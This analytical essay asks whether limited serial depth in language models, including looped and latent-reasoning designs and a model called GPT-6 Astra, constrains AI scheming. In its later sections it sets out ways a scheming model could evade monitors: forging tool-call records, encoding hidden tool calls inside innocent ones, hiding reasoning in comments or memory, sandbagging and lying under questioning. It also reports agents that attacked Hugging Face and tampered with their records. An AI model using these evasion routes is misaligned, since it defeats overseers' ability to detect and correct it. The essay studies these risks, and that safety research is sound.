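For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of a million tokens, Redwood's formula for NLS depth gives 89 serial steps per layer.

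| Design | Layers between readable points | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 60 | 5,340 |
| Whole stack looped twice | 120 | 10,680 |
| 1,000 latent steps | 60,000 | 5.3 million |
| Looped twice with one shared store, 1,000 tokens | about 60,000 | 5.3 million |

If ordinary models got deeper by 22% a year, as Sheffield and colleagues forecast, they would match the looped model in three and a half years and the model with 1,000 latent steps in about 35. In the last row, the same two loops give either 120 layers or 60,000, depending on the storage rule.

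Sheffield and colleagues apply the same multiplication to several related designs. In one, the model reasons in new tokens that have no human meaning. In another, it feeds back a weighted mixture of word vectors instead of choosing a word.

### What the full-bandwidth models gained, and how much depth they used

Wang, Cai and colleagues avoid training their model one token at a time by running it over the whole text several times. Each pass takes the vectors from the previous pass, shifts them one token to the right and processes all the tokens in parallel. To limit the added computation, the first 75% of training uses only ordinary passes. Training takes 1.28 to 1.5 times the usual computation, depending on the schedule. Generating a token afterwards takes less than 1% more computation than usual.

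The largest models had a billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens. The table gives percentage scores after instruction tuning. The full-bandwidth model here used 1.5 times the usual training computation and processed each prompt twice.

| Test | Ordinary, 400B tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400B tokens | Ordinary, 1T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 68.4 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
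| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 46.4 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 44.9 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 40.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

The fairest comparison would have been an ordinary model trained on 600 billion tokens, which would have taken about the same compute, but the researchers didn't train one. The full-bandwidth model still did better on three of the four tests than the ordinary model trained on a trillion tokens, so the gain looks real at this size.

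Before instruction tuning, the full-bandwidth models also wrote shorter solutions to maths problems. The effect weakened after training on examples of ordinary written reasoning. Wang, Cai and colleagues suspect that those examples taught the models to write out every step again, and that training a model on its own solutions might keep them short.

Another of their experiments bears on whether the model reasons along the hidden chain. When a service resumes an old conversation, it may have only the text and need to rebuild the stored attention results. For a full-bandwidth model, rebuilding them exactly means repeating every step in order. The researchers instead used three parallel passes on four maths solutions averaging 420 tokens. The rebuilt results gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions, and most of the small remaining error also appeared when the researchers supplied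 the true vectors.

The design allowed an unbroken chain of about 420 forward passes, but three were enough to reproduce almost everything the model had computed from its text. A circuit that copies this behaviour would therefore need only about three times the depth of an ordinary model. Three passes were probably enough because pre-training never used more than that, so it never rewarded a longer chain. Reinforcement learning on whole solutions could reward one, but Wang, Cai and colleagues only sketched how that might work and did not test it.

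Follow-up work gives later tokens access to more of the earlier computation. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), each token can use the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks at the previous token, as well as that token's final vector.

### DiffusionGemma's internal states

Google's DiffusionGemma shows why it matters whether people can read what passes between steps. It has the same basic layers as Gemma 4 26B A4B, which writes one token at a time, but it starts with random tokens in 256 positions and revises them all together over up to 48 rounds. Each round passes on the current tokens and one vector per position, which is the probability-weighted average of the embeddings of all the tokens the model is considering there.

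Engels and colleagues find that DiffusionGemma is 28.6 times as deep as Gemma 4 if those states count as opaque, and 1.1 times as deep if they count as readable. The first figure is below 48 because each extra round adds only about 12,400 serial steps, compared with 21,235 for a Gemma 4 pass over a full context. In practice, DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would make its opaque depth about ten times Gemma 4's. It writes 256 tokens in those rounds, whereas Gemma 4 would need 256 passes in sequence.

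To test which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues restricted each vector to its eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability above 3%. Scores on programming, maths and science stayed the same, so the model doesn't seem to rely on the information they removed. On 800 prompts from real users, the more likely tokens were mostly guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. Monitors also extracted information about as well from DiffusionGemma's written reasoning as from Gemma 4's.

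This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, but not for latent reasoning in general. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from word embeddings, which ties them to words, whereas COCONUT and the full-bandwidth transformer pass on the raw vector. Engels and colleagues warn that different training, such as extensive reinforcement learning on outcomes, could make the states much harder to read. Even readable states don't fully explain how the model reached an answer, because every position can change in every round and later words can influence earlier ones.

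### The report about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal vectors.) Ryan Greenblatt thought that, if the report was accurate, the use of recurrent depth might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

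Other researchers gave more specific reasons for concern to the press or on social media. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company might be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project worried that other companies would go further even if OpenAI didn't.

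Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring written reasoning, but that such monitoring was fragile and getting worse for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. He did not say whether Astra used loops.

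If "depth" means the longest hidden chain over a whole answer, Pachocki's statement rules out a model that takes hundreds of latent steps. If it means the depth for one token, the statement does not rule out loops that share their stored results, though nothing public indicates that Astra has them. Outsiders also cannot calculate Astra's depth from the statement, because GPT-4's depth is secret. The LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three to four loops, assuming that one pass through Astra is somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4.

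A looped model can write out its reasoning like any other model, and the loops only add computation before each token. Some of the coverage exaggerated what looping does. Kahn wrongly describes a looped model's final answer as its only output in natural language. He also reports savings of 50% to 90% in computing power, far more than the 6.8% to 18% that SMELT found with budgets matched.

### Is a doubling small?

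Raschka thinks Astra probably uses loops, but he considers looping a minor change and expects that better data and training explain most of the model's success. In his view, looping has much the same effect as adding layers. It doesn't hide reasoning that the model would otherwise write, and it isn't needed to explain why Astra writes less, since more capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He notes that among earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar results, and nobody takes this as a sign that some of Sol's reasoning is hidden.

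Sheffield and colleagues agree that a looped model need not be deeper than an ordinary one, since running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as 120 separate layers. They worry about total depth, because open-weight models have hardly become deeper in recent years and even a doubling would equal years of growth. They say the cause of Astra's reduced monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

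The two views can both be right about the mechanism. If looping is like adding layers, then looping a whole stack twice is like doubling the number of layers, which developers have rarely done between generations. Raschka's comparison of Luna and Sol shows that shorter reasoning is poor evidence of hidden steps. It is less reassuring about how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, because a larger model can also do more of this.

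How much a doubling adds is uncertain. The LessWrong post cites an estimate from research on no-CoT time horizons that models with 1.3 times as many layers have twice the horizon. Taken literally, this means that doubling the layers would lengthen the horizon about sixfold. But the estimate is tentative and comes from open models that differ in many other ways. Repeating the same layers probably also helps less than adding new ones. In one informal test on long lists of small calculations, Astra could follow chains roughly three times as long as the other OpenAI models, but this could be due to better training rather than loops.

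Researchers also disagree about how much hidden depth is safe. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, earlier counted a model as reasoning mainly in text if no hidden path exceeded 100,000 serial operations. He put GPT-3's forward pass at about 400, so 250 loops would stay within his limit. Geoffrey Irving, who has been asking circuit complexity experts about this kind of argument, reports that a limit on depth gives little protection unless it is very low. He considers a limit in the hundreds no real limit. The doubling constructions support his view for problems that parallelise well, but not for plans whose steps combine several earlier steps.

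Greenblatt's remaining concern is that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low for now and could raise it later with little or no retraining, whereas adding layers to an ordinary model is harder. The published evidence suggests that whether a model can use more loops without retraining depends on how the developer trained it. Huginn, which was trained with varying loop counts, still worked with 64 loops. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), the loss of a small model trained only with two loops rose from 2.93 at two loops to 3.03 at three, 3.16 at four and 3.53 at six, though a little fine-tuning might change this.

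A developer could also train the next model with more loops from the start. So far, loop counts have fallen as models have grown, from an average of 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and then two in Nanbeige, SMELT and Loopie, the 20-billion-parameter model from Gao and colleagues. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) presents a method for using more loops, but tests it only up to about 1.7 billion parameters. Apart from the unconfirmed case of Astra, no public evidence shows any of these designs working at frontier scale.

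For this reason, Redwood Research asks companies to disclose not only depth but also whether their AI agents send one another internal vectors or parts of their stored attention states, and whether the agents keep shared memories in a form people can't read.

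## What the evidence implies for the cost of silent strategic reasoning

People who expect limited depth to hold back scheming rely on four claims:

- Scheming takes several reasoning steps that build on one another, at least on the occasions that matter.
- The model has to take those steps inside a forward pass, because a monitor would notice them in the text.
- Serial depth is scarce and grows slowly.
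- Layers that work on strategy can't work on the task.

If all four claims are true, a schemer has to either write down something incriminating or do its job worse. But each claim holds for only some kinds of scheming.

### How many dependent steps scheming takes

Sheffield and colleagues call a dangerous task "serially-loaded" if it seems to need a lot of sequential reasoning. Their examples are starting an unauthorised copy of a model inside the company, plotting to disempower humanity, and doing well in training to gain power later. The last looks much easier than the other two. Carlsmith thinks a model could decide on it with very little reasoning, and most of the time it then only has to act as a well-behaved model would.

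The tester who wrote the questions about Belgrade and the Danube guesses that simple sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, might take three hops at most. The tester also guesses that sandbagging that survives a determined search would take a moderate to high number, and that escape or takeover would take many. Astra can already chain four or five well-known facts, so on these guesses only simple sandbagging is clearly within its reach.

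How many steps it takes to wait for an opportunity depends on what the model is waiting for. Carlsmith mentions an example from Paul Christiano in which the sign is the factors of RSA-2048, which overseers couldn't fake because the number is so large. Checking the factors only takes a multiplication, which is mostly parallel work. But a sign that obvious may never come, or may come after the model has helped its developers close off every route to power. A model that acts on weaker signs has to work out whether somebody planted them.

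Lying under questioning also takes extra reasoning. Carlsmith points out that an innocent suspect can remember the night of the murder, while the murderer has to invent details and keep them consistent. This is somewhat easier for a language model because its earlier lies are in the text and it can read them back in at the first layer, so only the difference between the story and the truth has to stay hidden.

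The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 suggests that some schemes need less hidden reasoning than researchers had assumed. The agents forged records of their tool calls, the requests a model makes to run programs or searches. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a model in that position only has to find a way to forge the calls, rather than form a complete plan for getting past its monitors, because the forged calls can then give it somewhere to think unobserved.

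### Whether the steps have to stay inside a forward pass

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, other things being equal, until interpretability methods offer as much insight as the written reasoning does.

One result in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* suggests how much a schemer gains by staying silent. Astra acted as a monitor on 263 cases from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an agent does an ordinary job while secretly pursuing a harmful one. Astra had to give its verdict immediately. At a false alarm rate of 1.5% on harmless cases, it caught 99% of the sabotage when it saw the agent's reasoning and actions, but only 54% when it saw the actions alone. A monitor with time to think would presumably do better on actions alone, so the real gap may be smaller.

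A scheming model can also hide its reasoning without fitting it all into one forward pass. Current models sometimes reason in code comments when their chain of thought is off, and a model that can forge tool calls could put its reasoning inside them. Ryan Greenblatt describes a more elaborate version, in which a model encodes each real tool call inside a harmless-looking one, and its own software decodes and runs it. Once that software exists, the model can carry out a long plan through text that looks innocent.

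Models have so far shown little sign of hiding reasoning in ordinary prose. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of this and concludes that the model's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that require less reasoning. Astra scored 75% on a test of encoding hidden messages and GPT-5.5 scored 74%, although Astra was far better at silent reasoning in general.

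Models now often write out their misaligned thoughts, but Sheffield and colleagues worry that developers are slowly pressuring them to stop, sometimes without meaning to. Training a model to produce acceptable answers can also change how it reasons, and a developer that keeps revising a model until its monitor stops flagging problems may only be teaching it not to write its misaligned thoughts down. These pressures affect both shallow and deep models, but a shallow model that stops writing out its plans also loses the ability to carry out long ones.

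### A fixed piece of reasoning in a model 16 times larger

Depth is scarcer when a piece of reasoning uses more of it. Suppose a model has 60 layers and 25 billion active parameters, so it performs about 50 billion operations per token. If checking for an opportunity takes 500 million operations and ten layers in sequence, the check uses 1% of the model's compute for that token and 17% of its depth.

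At the growth rate that Sheffield and colleagues assume, active parameters would grow 16-fold in about three and a half years. The check's share of compute would then fall by a factor of 16. On their fit, depth would grow by a factor of 16^0.26, or about 2.06, so the check's share of depth would only about halve.

| Model | Layers per token | Operations per token | Check's share of compute | Check's share of depth |
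|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 50 billion | 1% | 17% |
| Original, all layers run twice | 120 | 100 billion | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 16 times the active parameters | 123 | 800 billion | 0.06% | 8.1% |
| 16 times the active parameters, all layers run twice | 247 | 1.6 trillion | 0.03% | 4.1% |

Looping the small model twice cuts the check's share of depth by about as much as making the model 16 times larger, but only doubles the compute per token. If only half the layers repeat, as in the SMELT models, the depth rises to 90 layers and the check takes up 11% of it.

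The calculation assumes that the check takes the same number of operations and layers in every model. Better training could reduce both, and better overseers could increase them. Carlsmith suggests making staged opportunities more sophisticated so that a schemer has to think harder to recognise them. If that doubled the length of the chain, it would cancel the benefit of a 16-fold increase in model size.

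The calculation also treats a second pass as equivalent to new layers, which probably overstates the value of the second pass, and assumes that each loop keeps its own stored attention results. The 0.26 exponent describes NLS depth, which rises slightly with width, so the number of layers would grow a little less than the table shows.

Successive models from a single developer don't follow the trend closely. Between Kimi K2 and Kimi-K3, active parameters rose 3.25 times and layers 1.5 times, so the check's share of compute would fall by more than two-thirds and its share of depth by one-third. The width stayed at 7,168, so the check would take up as much of the residual stream as before. Between DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro, the check's share of compute would fall by a quarter, but its share of depth wouldn't fall.

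### When strategy uses up depth and when it doesn't

A scheming model often doesn't have to set aside a share of its depth on every token, because two chains of reasoning can run through the same layers side by side. Depth still matters because the model may have too few layers for a plan, or the plan may delay the answer.

Let *u* be the number of layers the model needs to understand its situation well enough to start scheming, *s* the number for the strategic reasoning, and *o* the number for turning the result into a different output. The reasoning fits in a single pass if

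*u* + *s* + *o* ≤ *L*

where *L* is the number of layers the model can use. If the sum is larger than *L*, extra width doesn't help, unless the model can find a more parallel way to do the reasoning.

Suppose a 60-layer model needs 15 layers to understand the request, 20 to check for an opportunity and ten to act on the result. The total is 45, so the check fits. The task can still use all 60 layers, because the answer doesn't have to wait for the check unless the check finds something. The check therefore takes some width from the task but no depth, and a deeper model would not reduce the width it uses.

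Sabotage is different because the model first has to work out the right answer. If choosing and inserting the flaw takes 30 layers, a 60-layer model can silently sabotage only tasks it can solve in the first 30. A task that takes 40 layers to solve would bring the total to 70, which doesn't fit in one forward pass. In a 123-layer model, the limit rises to 93 layers. But developers give larger models harder tasks, so solving them will use some of the extra layers.

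To get his figure of 0.1%, Carlsmith assumed that the task waits for the strategic reasoning. For a check that runs alongside the task, the share of compute it uses is a better guide to the overhead, and that share falls quickly as models grow. He points out that a model that spends too much thought on looking for opportunities risks doing worse on its task and being penalized for it. The effect on performance might be large enough for training to penalize if the check used 1% of the compute, but at 0.06% it could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

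Carlsmith also raises a possible disadvantage of scheming that doesn't depend on layers. Someone who loves stacking bricks may well do it better than someone who does it for a distant reward, because all of the first person's tastes and habits serve the work. A schemer might be at a similar disadvantage compared with a model that cares directly about the task. Carlsmith considers this speculative and gives it little weight.

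### Plans that have to be revised

The case that depth still limits scheming rests mainly on Sheffield and colleagues' point that a model eventually has to develop one plan and revise it. A model can't look for flaws in a plan before making it, or repair them before finding them. Extra width lets it draft many plans at once, but each round of revision has to wait for the previous one. If a round takes 15 layers, a 60-layer model can fit at most four, and a model with 16 times the active parameters can fit at most eight.

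Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from complexity theory. They infer from Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's result on Markov decision processes that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. That result doesn't rule out decent short plans, so Astra's weak scores on sudoku and kenken are more direct evidence about present models.

Rough estimates suggest that getting past a good monitor takes much more depth than models have now. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that twice GPT-4's depth isn't enough to devise a robust way of forging tool calls, but that ten or twenty times might be. It also cites a rough calculation by Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena. If depth grew 22% a year, that increase would take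 9 to 10.5 years. A developer could reach that depth much sooner by adding loops, if models could use them well.

Readers of the Astra test disagreed about how worrying its result was. One thought that four minutes of human-equivalent planning was enough for a model to ask "do I want to escape?" and think of harmless-looking ways to explore, and that it could do this any number of times during a long task. Another replied that even 15 to 60 minutes wasn't enough to plan far ahead, evade good monitors or escape, if AI companies were moderately competent.

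The second reader is probably right about long plans. A thousand silent four-minute thoughts aren't equivalent to one 67-hour thought, because results that the model hasn't written down can't return to the early layers. But repetition gives a model many chances to detect an unusually good opportunity, and that may be enough for a scheming model that can wait for one.

### Conclusions stored in the weights

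A model doesn't have to derive a conclusion that training has already stored in its parameters. The reasoning behind scheming is easy to find in public text, and Carlsmith got an explanation of deceptive alignment from GPT-4 in 2023. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* found that models can silently combine new facts that appeared in the same training document. Training on a document that contains the whole argument from "a model has long-term goals" to "it should behave well in training" may therefore let a model replace a chain of inferences with something closer to a single lookup.

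Researchers can deliberately store beliefs in a model. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they write a short description of a fictional setting, have a language model generate many documents that treat it as true, and train on those documents. According to *Propensities Please* (2026), this systematically changes what a model believes, usually with little loss of ability. So a model can learn facts about its own situation without working them out each time. The further claim that ordinary training would store a scheming strategy rests more on argument than on experiment.

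A shallow model could also inherit conclusions from a deeper one. Sheffield and colleagues warn that training on a deep model's outputs might teach a shallow model skills it couldn't have developed by itself, or couldn't have developed while people were monitoring its text. They are especially concerned that it might learn to hide reasoning in innocent-looking words.

A stored rule for when to strike is harder to acquire. Training rarely if ever contains a real chance to seize power, so it can't reward a model for recognising one, but it can punish the model for acting on a fake one. A simple rule such as "act only when these five signs are present" would take few layers to apply, since the model can look for all five at once, but overseers who discovered the rule could stage those signs.

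A model can also plan once, perhaps in text that nobody reads, and save the plan as a note or a piece of code. Each later pass then only has to find the next step and carry it out. Carlsmith says his calculation may not apply to models with a memory that saves them from deciding again on every pass. A monitor can check that memory if it consists of text. But if it consists of internal vectors that persist between tasks, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the model's opaque depth as unbounded, because any amount of hidden computation could have gone into those vectors.

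Each step can also do more as models improve. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 59% on a Sally-Anne test of false beliefs and Astra scored 99%. On causal reasoning, they scored 44% and 100%. A schemer needs both abilities because it has to judge what its overseers believe and what its actions will cause. If a model learns to recognise in five layers what used to take ten, the check's share of depth halves, as it would with 16 times the active parameters.

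These ways around the depth limit work best for behaving well under observation, which a model can do by habit. They help less with sabotage, where the best flaw to introduce depends on the task, or with judging an opportunity unlike any in training. Astra's performance as a monitor suggests that judging what a reviewer will notice remains hard. On the SHADE-Arena cases where it saw only actions, it caught 54% of the sabotage, compared with 56% for GPT-5.5.

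### Flat layer counts and rising scores

Layer counts in open models have barely changed since 2020, and OpenAI says its frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Yet models' test scores without written reasoning have risen fast, including on tasks that seem to need several dependent steps.

Greater depth can't explain most of this rise, even on the estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the no-CoT time horizon. Horizons doubled about once a year, so GPT-5.5's should be about eight times that of GPT-4, which came out three years earlier. Astra's horizon of 18.7 minutes is about six times GPT-5.5's three minutes, and so about fifty times GPT-4's. For depth alone to explain this, Astra would need about 4.4 times as many layers as GPT-4. Even doubling the depth would account for only a sixfold rise, leaving a factor of about eight unexplained.

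Better knowledge and better use of the existing layers probably explain the rise up to GPT-5.5. The sixfold jump from there to Astra may have a different cause. By the same estimate, doubling the depth would produce a rise of that size, and Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. The match may be a coincidence, since the estimate and Astra's horizon are very uncertain. But Astra also improved from 4% to 20% on a task called Hash, which the researchers say needs serial reasoning. Adding 1,000 filler tokens raised that score by only 4.5 points, so a lack of room for parallel work doesn't seem to have limited earlier models.

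Redwood Research proposes a way to separate the effect of architecture from general progress. A company would fine-tune its models to answer without written reasoning, then compare how much a change in architecture improves those answers with how much it improves the model overall. If silent reasoning improves much more than expected from past experience, the new architecture is a likely cause. No company has published such a comparison. Astra is above the perplexity trend, which suggests that architecture has an effect, but changes in training could also explain this.

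Slow growth in depth is less reassuring if models are still getting better at using the layers they have. A large model has to use its layers for many other things, so it may never come close to the one layer per hop that Yao and colleagues' small transformers needed. But even a twofold gain in efficiency would help a scheming model as much as several years of added depth.

### What the scheming questions measure

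Astra's 92% on the scheming questions with numeric answers means it can find the strategic answer when asked. It doesn't show whether the model would think of the question unprompted or has any goal that would make it act on the answer. The researchers put Astra's horizon on these questions at about 20 minutes but say the figure isn't meaningful, because Astra got nearly all of them right.

Motive is hard to measure with tests like these. In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo Research acknowledges that its scheming tests make ability hard to separate from inclination. It also expects the most capable models to detect more and more often that they are being tested. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors, but largely in tests where the model had been told to do so. In OpenAI's broader alignment tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security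 and safety restrictions.

Good behaviour in a honeypot test, which gives a model a realistic-looking chance to advance a hidden goal by misbehaving, is weak evidence of good motives. *Propensities Please* says that misbehaving in such a test is evidence of misalignment, but that refraining is no evidence against it. The second claim is slightly too strong, because if a test catches some schemers, a model that passes is at least a little less likely to be one. But passing becomes weaker evidence as models get better at recognising traps within a single forward pass, and a model's written reasoning need not contain any sign that it noticed.

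There are also reasons to doubt that a model that can scheme silently will want to. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that short stretches of reasoning mostly follow patterns from human text, and that these patterns are mostly benign. To overcome them, training would have to reward the kinds of misbehaviour that strongly favour schemers, and most of the cheating it now rewards is of other kinds. The post lowers the estimated chance of scheming from about 25% to 15% for the first AIs that can speed up alignment research tenfold, which it still considers high. According to the post, the argument should hold to some extent even if readable reasoning stops playing an important role, but it provides little evidence about vastly superhuman AIs.

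The Hugging Face attack is better evidence about real use than any of these tests, because the agents tampered with their records and nobody had set the situation up as a test. Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened because the agents had written down their reasoning. The agents may have needed to write it down to carry out the attack, as the depth argument predicts, or they may not have learned to leave it out.
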